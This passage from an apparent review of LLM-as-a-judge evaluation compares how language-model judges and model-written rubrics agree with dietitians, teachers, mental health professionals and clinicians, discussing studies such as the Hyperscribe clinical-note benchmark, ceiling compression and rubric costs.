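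The follow-up with lay users fits this explanation. The judge agreed with lay users on 80% of the diet prompts and with the dietitians on 64%. The 80% is close to the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on general questions. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the dietitians and lowered its agreement with the lay users, as one would expect if its default judgements were like those of a lay person.

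All of these differences are small in absolute terms. Each change after the expert instruction amounts to one prompt. The gain with the dietitians and the loss with the lay users could come from the same prompt, if the two groups disagreed about it and the judge changed from the lay users' preference to the dietitians'. The difference between 80% and 64% is four prompts. If the lay users and the dietitians differed only on those four, the most favourable case for the hypothesis, the p-value would still be 0.125.

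Explanations other than preference training could also account for the pattern. The simplest is the prompt, since a judge told to pick the "human-preferred" answer may well choose what ordinary people like, whatever its training. A general bias towards longer answers would produce the same pattern if lay users liked them too. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare one model before and after preference training. If training is responsible, agreement with lay users should rise more than agreement with experts. They could also train two copies of a model, one on lay comparisons and one on expert comparisons. Szymanski and colleagues did neither, and they offer the training explanation as an interpretation of their results.

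Newer evidence from another task, however, suggests that LLM judges do not generally inherit lay taste. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers had rated every summary. On three of the four criteria, both judges agreed much more closely with the experts than with the crowd workers. For coherence, the judges' agreement with the experts (alpha) was 0.52 and 0.56, and their agreement with the crowd workers was more than 0.6 lower.

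This counts against the idea that LLM judges always share lay preferences, but the test has two problems. First, the crowd workers' most common score was 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and they seem to have given each summary one general mark. Their agreement with the experts on coherence was 0.02. Such ratings may reflect inattention more than taste, and no judge could be expected to match them. Second, the LLM judges received the experts' definitions of the criteria and a description of each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 received neither when it chose the better answer overall.

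On the fourth criterion, fluency, both judges disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. The experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks. Gemma 3 matched the experts' scores on only 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. When the scores differed, the judges' were usually lower. This may be partly because the judges were instructed to penalise formatting problems. All the summaries were in lower case, which the experts evidently did not penalise.

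Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' scores from the judges' internal activity. On fluency, these reached an alpha of about 0.56 for Gemma 3 and 0.60 for Qwen 3.5, even though the judges' own scores had negative alphas. Some of that improvement must come from learning how high the experts tended to score. But it suggests that a model can hold information about what experts value that its scores don't reflect. A judge that disagrees with dietitians may therefore need better instructions or some calibration on expert ratings, and not necessarily more knowledge of nutrition.

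### Later studies of safety

Other researchers have since found judges too generous about safety in the same two fields. The closest follow-up on diet is *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of questions about Indonesian patients' nutrition reports. One dietitian, two nutritionists and two small model judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 50 model answers from 1 to 5. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappas. The first row compares two of the experts, and the others compare each judge with the three experts' average score.

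| | Factuality | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

On factuality and completeness, both judges' agreement with the experts was fairly close to the experts' agreement with each other. On safety, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers an average of 1.14 points higher than the experts did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.58 points higher. But the experts also differed widely on safety, with average scores of 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66. The highest of these was close to GPT-4o-mini's average of 4.92.

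"Safe" may have had two meanings here, much as "clear" did for Szymanski's experts. GPT-4o-mini scored one benchmarked model's answers barely above the minimum for factuality (1.08) and completeness (1.04), but gave them 4.62 for safety, presumably because a useless answer contains nothing dangerous. When the experts' notes described an answer as cut off or as no answer at all, their average safety score was 1.5. A clinician has reason to score such answers low, since a patient who gets no usable diet plan may come to harm.

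The judges also had less information than the experts, who saw each patient's diagnosis and body measurements. The judges were given only a reference answer and the answer to be graded. In two cases, an answer described a trend of weight loss although the patient's record contained no weight history. The experts objected, but GPT-4o-mini, which could not check the claim without the record, gave both answers 4 for factuality and 5 for safety.

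In *CounselBench*, a much larger study, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Five professionals rated each answer, and nine LLM judges then applied the same rubric. The judges overrated the models' answers and overlooked safety concerns that the professionals had raised. A vague request for the preferred answer can't explain this result, because the rubric included a specific question about unauthorised medical advice.

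The professionals' ratings also show why one overall preference is a poor guide to safety. They rated Llama 3.3's answers highest overall, at 4.29 out of 5, but flagged 14% of them for advice that only a licensed professional should give, about twice the rate for the other two models. They also rated Llama 3.3 highest for fitting its answers to the person's situation, so the Szymanski experts' preference for short answers may not extend to detail specific to the client.

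The problem seems to be smaller for more factual qualities. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated replies in 1,000 conversations on seven attributes. According to the version published in 2026, LLM judges gave inflated scores overall but were reliable on guidance and informativeness. They were less precise on empathy and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues against averaging their scores when one judge is an outlier on safety, although it used only one psychologist as its reference.

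Judges did better in the psychosis study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, where clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped turn their idea of a safe reply into the seven criteria. The human consensus came from people who were not clinicians. The result shows that a judge and lay raters can apply clinicians' written criteria in much the same way, but a clinician reading the same replies might still have objected to something the criteria left out.

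## Criteria written by experts, clients and language models

In the study of dietitians and psychologists, the researchers inferred criteria from the reasons the experts gave for choosing between answers. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked for the criteria directly. Experts, lay users and language models wrote criteria for the same tasks, first without seeing any chatbot answers and then after reading three. This also let the researchers look for criteria drift among specialists, which the EvalGen researchers had observed only among developers.

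### Six tasks in nutrition and algebra

*Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from three groups. The experts were five registered dietitians, with an average of 12 years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, with an average of eight. Of the ten lay users, five had received advice from a dietitian or nutritionist, and five had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. The five models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

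Each field had three scenarios. In nutrition, someone trying to control their blood sugar asked about a cinnamon breakfast cereal, a woman with Crohn's disease asked which foods to eat and avoid, and a 230-pound man asked which diets would help him lose weight. In mathematics, students asked for hints on an equation with fractions, feedback on a wrong solution to a problem about two cars, and an explanation of the quadratic formula.

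For each scenario, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the user's message alone, then about fifteen minutes reading three answers, noting what they liked, disliked or would change, and adding or revising criteria. The models followed the same two steps. The answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so three of the five models were given one of their own answers.

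### Criteria for a breakfast cereal

For the cereal question, one dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. The daily value is the reference amount on US food labels. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o's criterion required a "detailed assessment" of the added sugars and their potential impact.

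A judge can check the dietitian's criterion against the labels of the recommended cereals. GPT-4o's criterion leaves the judge to decide how much detail is enough, so a judge that favours long answers will probably pass most of them. The weight-loss criteria differed in the same way. One dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting by name, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's criterion required the answer to advise against "potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans". Most dietitians would accept Gemini's criterion, but it doesn't specify which diets are harmful, and a judge that can't identify them will make application errors that a more specific rubric would prevent.

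The models' lists covered many of the right topics. Before reading any answers, the models wrote as many criteria about diet safety as the dietitians did, and more about seeing a medical professional. The clearest omission was follow-up questions. The dietitians often wanted the chatbot to ask the user for more information, such as their dietary history, because advice that is correct in general can still be unsuitable for a particular person. None of the models wrote such a criterion, before or after reading the answers.

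Specific criteria can also be wrong. One dietitian wanted the woman with Crohn's disease to be told to drink half an ounce of fluid for every pound of body weight, a formula that takes only her weight into account.

One teacher's criterion for the problem about the two cars is worse. The cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student wrote 40t = 60t and concluded that t = 40/60. The teacher wanted the answer to tell the student that they had divided when they should have subtracted. But subtracting gives 20t = 0, which means the cars meet as they set off. The student's main mistake was the equation. The two distances should add up to 120 miles, so 40t + 60t = 120 and t = 1.2 hours. The teacher may have covered this in another criterion, but a judge that applied this one perfectly would reward misleading feedback. Szymanski and colleagues give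 it as an example of expert knowledge, but they did not have other experts check the criteria.

### What changed after reading the answers

The table shows the average number of criteria that each person or model wrote on selected topics, apparently totalled across the three scenarios. The "after" columns count only new and revised criteria.

| | Experts before | Experts after | Lay users before | Lay users after | Models before | Models after |
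|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Nutrition: layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nutrition: diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nutrition: all topics | 22.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics: layout | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
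| Mathematics: positive support | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics: all topics | 14.4 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The experts and lay users often added a criterion because an answer had left something out or got something wrong. A dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling because one answer had recommended both. Another dietitian objected to the phrase "likely high" and wanted the answer to call added sugar "high" whenever it exceeded 20% of the daily value. Lay users asked for a calorie threshold and for a tutor that would guide the student to the answer before pointing out the error.

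The models mostly turned what they had read into requirements. After reading an answer that multiplied both sides of the equation by 4 to remove the fractions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a criterion that answers identify this as the next step. Claude 3.5 Haiku required answers to point out the cereal's high sugar content only after reading one that did, whereas a dietitian had asked for the sugar content from the start. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the models did not add criteria about missing or faulty content.

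People copied features of the answers too. After reading an answer that opened by saying the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wanted every answer to give its verdict right away. Experts also began to ask for bulleted lists and encouragement, while lay users had wanted a clear layout from the beginning. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that all three groups converged on visible features of the answers. The counts support this for the experts, who wrote no layout criteria in either field before seeing the answers. The support is weaker for the models, whose layout criteria became more common in mathematics but less common in nutrition. The models' criteria about positive support also became less common.

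These averages come from very small groups. An average of 1.4 is only seven criteria from five dietitians, and one person could have written most of them. A lower count after reading the answers doesn't mean people cared less about a topic, since a dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no reason to write the same criterion again. The counts therefore can't show that the answers narrowed anyone's attention, which Szymanski and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the decreases.

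### Direct contradictions

Some criteria conflicted. One from Claude 3.5 Sonnet required the answer about cereal to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while one dietitian wanted the answer to avoid the term. For the equation with fractions, a teacher wanted the chatbot to stop after the first step and wait for the student to do it, but a criterion from GPT-4o required a breakdown of the next steps. The student had asked for hints without the answer, so the teacher's criterion fits the request better.

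In both cases, a judge could apply the model's criterion correctly and mark an answer down for doing what the expert wanted. But each conflict is between one expert and one model, and the experts also contradicted each other. After reading explanations of the quadratic formula, one teacher wrote that the answer should not describe what the discriminant does, meaning the part of the formula that shows how many real solutions an equation has. Another wanted the answer to include the discriminant's implications. The researchers did not count both kinds of conflict, so their results don't show that models conflict with experts more than experts conflict with each other.

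### Did the models get a fair test?

The models' failure to criticise the answers may come partly from their prompt. The interviewers had people note what they disliked or would change in the answers, whereas the models were prompted only to refine their criteria or create new ones. The prompt also required each criterion to be a single true-or-false sentence, and it included no instruction to think like a dietitian or a teacher. Szymanski and colleagues kept the prompt minimal to make the comparison simple, and they accept that better prompting could produce different criteria.

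Later research has tried stronger models and better prompts, but with rubrics from different experts and no lay users. Most of it uses HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the criteria.

Showing a model good examples can improve its criteria. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-14B the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions before it wrote its own. The share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the model's rubric fell from 56% to 41%. The rank correlation between scores from the two kinds of rubric rose from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order. The examples also made the model repeat itself more.

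Some of the errors in that study were mechanical. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Without examples, the model wrote ten criteria for it, five of which deducted points for good behaviour. For instance, an answer would lose four points if it "does not downplay the urgency of complications". With the examples, only one criterion in twelve had this fault. Such errors are weak evidence about whether the model understood childbirth, but they probably help explain why the rubrics written without examples gave an average score of about −0.04, compared with 0.37 for the physicians' rubrics.

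A model can also find faults when instructed to. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) built a procedure in which GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, keeps the best and extends it. In one step, the model writes deliberately bad answers, a separate reviewer model lists their defects, and a further prompt turns those defects into criteria. This step raised the average rank correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. Two rounds of the whole procedure reached 0.428, compared with 0.359 for the first drafts. The correlation is still modest, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

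The most informative test so far, *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), used much newer models. Three models wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions without seeing any answers. GPT-5.6 Terra then answered the questions and edited each answer to meet every criterion in a model's rubric. If a rubric captured what physicians wanted, the edited answers should also meet more of the physicians' criteria. With rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5, the edits gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had missed. With rubrics from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the gains were not statistically significant.

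Edits that made the answers worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra changed the answers to fail the models' criteria, the answers also stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. The models' rubrics covered much of what made the answers good but little of what physicians found missing. Szymanski and colleagues saw something similar in 2024, when models mostly described what was already in the answers, but the newer models can't have copied from the answers, because they hadn't seen them. Perhaps a model tends to require what models usually write anyway.

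The physicians' criteria may also be part of the explanation. Answers edited to meet all of them gained little or nothing on the models' rubrics, so the criteria that an answer misses may tend to be unusual, whoever writes them.

### Better judgement or anchoring?

The experts changed their criteria after reading answers. This may have improved the criteria, or it may be a sign of anchoring, in which people's standards depend too much on what they have just seen. Szymanski and colleagues raise both possibilities and compare anchoring to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones.

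The rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling looks like better judgement. The same dietitian had also ruled out two other diets, probably for similar reasons, and nobody can list every bad diet in advance.

The layout criteria look more like anchoring. The timings suggest that participants finished one scenario before starting the next, so they had already read three answers when they began the second and six when they began the third. If the first answers had taught them that layout matters, some of them should have included it in their next list before reading more answers, but no dietitian or teacher did. The interviewers may have contributed to this by asking what type of information the answer should include. But lay users heard the same questions and still wrote layout criteria before reading the answers.

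The dietitians' criteria about clarity followed the same pattern, but there is more reason to think they reflected a real standard, because experts in the earlier comparison of chatbot answers also preferred short answers that a client could follow. Dietitians may always value clarity but only think to write it down when an answer is confusing.

The study had no control group, so some of the additions may have come from having another fifteen minutes to think. Researchers could give one group of experts the extra time without showing them any answers. They could also show two groups different answers and then have each group rate the other's new criteria. If the criteria seemed useful only to experts who had seen the same answers, that would suggest anchoring.

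Language models can write better criteria when they see an answer first. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Voices, One Reward*, using general questions for which the better answer was known. On one benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B picked the better answer 52% of the time with criteria it had written from the question alone, and 64% of the time with criteria it had written after seeing a sample answer. Accuracy rose to 75% when the model also wrote separate criteria in five roles, including user, domain expert and educator. The result may not carry over to nutrition, but it counts against a general rule that models should write criteria before seeing any answers.

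### The staged workflow

Szymanski and colleagues recommend such a rule as part of a staged workflow. Experts first write criteria from the task alone, so that the answers can't influence them. At the same stage, a model writes basic checks that an answer covers everything the user asked for, and helps people turn vague wishes into statements that a judge can check. Lay users contribute later, during usability tests, when they will be reading answers anyway. If there is enough money and time, the experts then return to look for errors and omissions, working slowly and annotating the answers instead of ranking them. Teams can leave some criteria broad on purpose, to mark questions that still need discussion.

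Nobody has yet shown that this workflow produces better evaluations. Szymanski and colleagues didn't try it in practice or test whether the source of the criteria affects how reliable a judge's scores are. Other researchers have measured the effect of changing only the rubric, and Chen and colleagues cite results in which judges were much more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

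The study's counts favour requiring experts to write criteria again after reading the answers. The dietitians wrote more safety criteria after reading the answers than before, and they wrote all of their criteria about ease of understanding afterwards. If the kidney clinic skipped this stage, it would save about fifteen minutes per expert for each scenario but might never get its rule about salt substitutes. The first stage is valuable too, since most of the dietitians' criteria about follow-up questions came from it.

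Developers often bring experts in late. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked in teams evaluating language models. Many developers said they needed to get the system working satisfactorily before calling on experts. By then, the system has produced plenty of outputs that could influence the experts' criteria. Two of the domain experts wanted time to think before discussing criteria with a group, which fits the advice to have experts write a first list on their own.

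Experts may also not have the final say over which criteria are used. One participant described a team that implemented only the requirements "they think the LLM could correctly do". This avoids some application errors but creates a criteria mismatch.

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks observing a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. Teaching experts helped to write the criteria, but they tired of repetitive tasks and found the criteria hard to write because of their limited knowledge of AI. The team ended up combining expert reviews with the developers' own judgement and scores from an LLM judge.

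## Clinicians' rubrics and model-written rubrics for clinical notes

An April 2026 study of clinical notes tested whether differences between experts' and models' criteria affect a judge's scores. Clinicians and a language model wrote rubrics for the same patient visits, and the researchers checked whether the two kinds of rubric ranked notes in the same order. On notes from the newest versions of an AI tool, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This is strong evidence for model-written criteria, though less strong than the comparison suggests, because clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other less on these notes than on notes from earlier versions.

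Canvas Medical, which sells software for electronic health records, makes Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to a visit and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests each new version on 823 cases. Of these, 736 come from real visits by 168 patients, and OpenAI's o3 generated the other 87. A companion paper reports the team's comparison of the rubrics.

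### Writing a rubric and getting it accepted

Each case has its own rubrics, since a good note about a psychiatric visit contains different things from a good note about chemotherapy. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues handled this variety differently, by drawing checklists from clinicians' comments on AI-written notes. They used data from more than 21,000 visits.

Two of the study's 20 clinicians worked independently on each Hyperscribe case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the tool, and labelled one best and one worst. Each clinician then wrote criteria, typically five, and weighted them. o3 wrote one rubric per case from the same case materials, without picking a best and a worst note.

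An LLM judge then scores notes against the rubric:

score = 100% × sum of (weight × satisfaction) / sum of weights

Satisfaction is 1 for a criterion that the note fully meets and 0 for one that it doesn't meet at all.

The team accepted a clinician's rubric only if it reliably separated the two labelled notes. The judge scored each note three times, and the lowest score for the best note had to exceed the highest score for the worst.

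Suppose a patient with kidney disease tells her doctor that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy. She also mentions that her father had a stroke, and the doctor orders a potassium test. A clinician writes three criteria for this invented visit:

- The note records that she stopped the tablets, and why (weight 5).
- The note records the potassium test (weight 3).
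- The note lists the stroke as her father's and not hers (weight 2).

The best note meets the first two criteria but is vague about who had the stroke, so the judge gives it credit for the third in only one run. The worst note leaves out the tablets and is just as vague about the stroke. The table shows the scores, and what they would have been if the clinician had swapped the weights of the first and third criteria.

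| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best note, weights 5, 3, 2 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Worst note, weights 5, 3, 2 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Best note, weights 2, 3, 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Worst note, weights 2, 3, 5 | 30% | 30% | 80% |

With the original weights, the best note's lowest score (80%) is above the worst note's highest (50%), so the rubric passes. With the swapped weights, the best note's lowest score (50%) is below the worst note's highest (80%), so the rubric fails, even though the best note still has the higher average. The swapped weights put half of the points on a criterion that the judge can't apply consistently to these notes.

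The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed. The team used 1,646 of those, two for each case. The median difference between the judge's scores for the same note was zero. Using the accepted rubrics, the judge scored the best note a median of 82.9 percentage points above the worst.

The procedure made a large gap likely, because the clinicians wrote their criteria knowing which two notes they had to separate, and the team discarded rubrics that failed to do so. A rubric could pass because a trivial criterion happened to distinguish the two notes. One clinician said that some cases felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system.

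The test offers some protection against application errors, because a rubric that the judge badly misapplies will probably fail it. It may also exclude good criteria that the judge can't apply, just as the team in Chiang's interviews implemented only the requirements it thought a model could apply. The clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to turn into criteria, and one said that the rubrics "tended to be very generic" as a result.

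### How the rankings changed

Each of seven versions of Hyperscribe generated ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. The judge scored the notes using each clinician's rubric and o3's, which gave three rankings of the same ten notes. The team compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The team measures agreement between clinicians by comparing two rankings of the ten notes that the same judge produced, each from a different clinician's rubric. No clinician ranked the notes directly.

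| Version | Median score | Lower quartile | Median tau, two clinicians | Median tau, clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by note section | 83.3% | 58.5% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
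| 6. Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed clearly more with each other than with o3's. In versions 5 and 6 they agreed more with o3's, and in version 7 the two levels of agreement were equal. On another measure, how far a note's position differed between rankings, the clinicians' rubrics were closer to o3's than to each other in all three later versions. The difference was about 1.8 places between a clinician's rubric and o3's, and about 2.0 places between two clinicians' rubrics. Two random rankings of ten notes would differ by 3.3 places on average.

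None of these figures is high. Ten notes make 45 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics rank about 32 of those pairs in the same order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

### Ceiling compression

When the team moved to newer language models in version 5, the median score jumped to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. The typical gap between notes shrank from 17–24 points to 8 or 9. With most notes near the top of the scale, small differences decide the ranking, an effect the team calls ceiling compression.

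The example of the patient with the blood pressure tablets shows why it lowers agreement. If several of the ten notes fail to mention that she stopped taking them, any sensible rubric will rank those notes last, and two clinicians' rankings will look alike. Once every note mentions this, one clinician's rubric may separate the notes by how they describe the father's stroke, and the other's by whether they give a date for the next visit. The rankings can then be almost unrelated, even though the clinicians' standards have not changed and both would agree that the tablets matter most.

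Studies of automatic metrics have found similar effects. *References Matter* (2025) reports that metrics generally correlated less well with human ratings on summaries by large language models than on older, weaker summaries. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes earlier work in which metrics' correlations with human judgement weakened among the best translation systems.

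High scores can also come from a judge that doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that several LLM judges gave inflated scores, bunched near the top of the scale. Giving the same judge worse material can help show whether its high scores reflect leniency or quality. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), judges that had scored reference texts almost uniformly high gave lower and more varied scores to real system outputs. Many notes from Hyperscribe's first four versions likewise scored low on the clinicians' rubrics, so the judge could detect at least some bad notes.

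### Did o3's rubrics get better?

The team argues that compression can't be the whole explanation, because o3's agreement with the clinicians held steady or rose while the clinicians' agreement with each other fell. If compression were the only cause, both should have fallen. The team concludes that the scores became compressed and, at the same time, the model's rubrics became better at ranking notes as clinicians' rubrics would.

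The second part of that conclusion is wrong if it means that the rubrics improved. Shah and colleagues list the 823 model-written rubrics as a one-off cost, so the same rubrics must have been used for all seven versions, and only the notes changed. At most, the figures show that o3's fixed rubrics matched the clinicians' better on the newer notes.

Even that change is small, with the average clinician–o3 tau rising from 0.38 in the first four versions to 0.44 in the last three. The average for pairs of clinicians fell from 0.53 to 0.41, so about two thirds of the reversal comes from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The clinician–o3 tau had already reached 0.44 in version 3, when agreement between clinicians was still much higher.

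One possible reason the same rubrics fit the newer notes better is that the two companies' new models differ more consistently in some quality that both o3 and the clinicians reward, such as completeness. In every set of ten notes, 25 of the 45 pairs consist of one OpenAI note and one Anthropic note, so this difference would raise tau without any better judgement of individual notes. The team could check this by calculating tau separately within each company's five notes.

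Ties are another possible cause. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that common versions of tau treat ties differently, and that many are undefined when every item in a ranking is tied. In practice, researchers then drop the case from the average. Deutsch and colleagues greatly raised the apparent accuracy of a translation metric by rounding its scores into a few broad groups, which created ties and removed difficult cases. As Hyperscribe's notes improved, more cases would have had ten perfect scores under at least one rubric. If those cases were dropped, the later taus describe a different set of cases from the earlier ones.

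The clinicians' lower agreement may have a cause besides compression. They wrote their criteria after comparing particular notes, so some criteria probably target mistakes that newer models no longer make. Those criteria would no longer distinguish one note from another, and the remaining criteria in each rubric might reflect one clinician's habits. A broad rubric that covered only what most clinicians want could then agree with each of the two clinicians better than they agreed with each other. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean that o3 understood the case better than either clinician.

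A human control would help here, like the one He, Shan and colleagues (2026) used in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* to examine LLM judges of software. On code summaries that human raters disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo matched the raters' median score much better than the raters matched each other. But when one of the human raters took the judge's place, that rater had a similarly large advantage. Much of the apparent advantage came from selecting summaries that the other raters had disagreed about.

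The Hyperscribe team didn't select cases this way, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But a third clinician could write rubrics as o3 did, without first picking a best and a worst note. If this clinician's rubrics also caught up with the original pair's in versions 5 to 7, the cause would be the notes or the way of writing rubrics, not anything particular to o3. The team could also compare early and late cases whose scores are equally spread out. If o3 still had a higher tau on the late cases, the difference would be unlikely to be due to compression.

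The team suggests that model-written rubrics are most reliable as substitutes for experts when scores fall within a narrow range, which is also when developers most want to detect small declines in quality. The evidence for this is weak, because the clinicians' rubrics agree least when the range is narrow, and that makes their level of agreement easiest to match. The team's other recommendation, that researchers report the spread of scores alongside any agreement figure, is better supported.

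### Limits of the comparison

A single judge applied all the rubrics. If it tends to miss cases where a relative's illness is recorded as the patient's own, it will miss them under both clinicians' rubrics and o3's, making the rankings look more alike than they should. This probably also raises agreement between clinicians, so it doesn't obviously explain o3's lead. It does mean that nobody knows how closely any of these rankings match how clinicians would rank the notes themselves.

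The judge's consistency doesn't settle that question either, because raters can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed the news summaries that Haldar and colleagues used. Crowd workers and experts barely agreed on these summaries, yet one crowd worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four.

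The team also points out that two rubrics can rank notes identically while rewarding different things. The o3 rubrics' criteria could therefore differ from the clinicians' in ways that didn't affect these rankings but would matter for another model's notes.

The rubrics assess whether a note faithfully documents the visit, not whether the clinician made good decisions. A note that correctly recorded a prescription for the wrong drug could still score 100%. The findings are also limited to one tool and provide little evidence about open questions such as diet advice, where experts have to judge the advice itself.

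A median of 95% doesn't mean that the notes are nearly perfect, either. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI-written notes were consistently worse than human ones, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to HealthDay, the study compared 11 AI tools with 18 human note takers on five recorded cases, using 30 raters who didn't know who had written each note. Five cases is a small sample, and the raters used a version of a general questionnaire whose original form had produced almost no agreement between raters in an emergency department. But people judged the notes in this study, unlike in the Hyperscribe rankings.

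Hyperscribe seems to have improved in practice. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments from clinicians who used it with patients between September and December 2025. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. The commenters were early adopters, who may be unusually keen on the tool. Some of their complaints were about problems that no rubric for notes would catch, such as being unable to stop a recording while it was paused.

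The lead authors work for Canvas Medical, which paid for the clinicians' work, and several of the clinicians are co-authors. The company benefits if its tool scores well and if cheap rubrics are good enough to test it. The team has prepared the anonymised cases and rubrics for public release, so independent researchers could repeat the rankings with another judge or with clinicians.

### A thousandfold saving on one part of the work

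The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project. The team estimates that, at $100 an hour, each accepted rubric cost about $29.50. o3's rubrics cost about two cents each, or $14 for all 823, which the team describes as a difference of about 1,000 times. The difference is larger if we count only the 1,646 clinician rubrics that the team used, which cost about $56 each.

This saving applies only to writing the rubrics. Generating and scoring about 57,000 notes across the seven versions cost another $25,000, which brings the total to about $117,000 with the clinicians' time included. Using only o3's rubrics would have reduced the total to roughly $25,000, about a fifth as much. The clinicians' rubrics can also be reused, so each further version costs about $3,600 to test and needs no new expert time unless the criteria have gone out of date.

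Clinicians also spent some of the 919 hours choosing the best and worst notes. Rubrics written by o3 can't replace these choices, which are the benchmark's only direct human judgements of the notes. The team could also use the choices to check o3's rubrics with the same acceptance test.

The team recommends using o3's rubrics for frequent tests over many cases, and clinicians' rubrics as the standard for checking o3's. This is sensible for comparing versions of one tool, where a missed criterion may not change which version scores higher. The team does not say how many of the rubrics clinicians need to write.

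## Physicians' criteria applied by model graders

The Hyperscribe team checked that its judge could separate a clinician's best note from the worst, but no clinician marked the notes against each criterion. In several medical benchmarks, by contrast, physicians write the criteria, and then both physicians and a judge decide whether an answer meets each one. If their verdicts differ, either one of them misapplied the criterion or the criterion is ambiguous, in which case physicians should also disagree with each other about it.

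### How OpenAI checked the HealthBench grader

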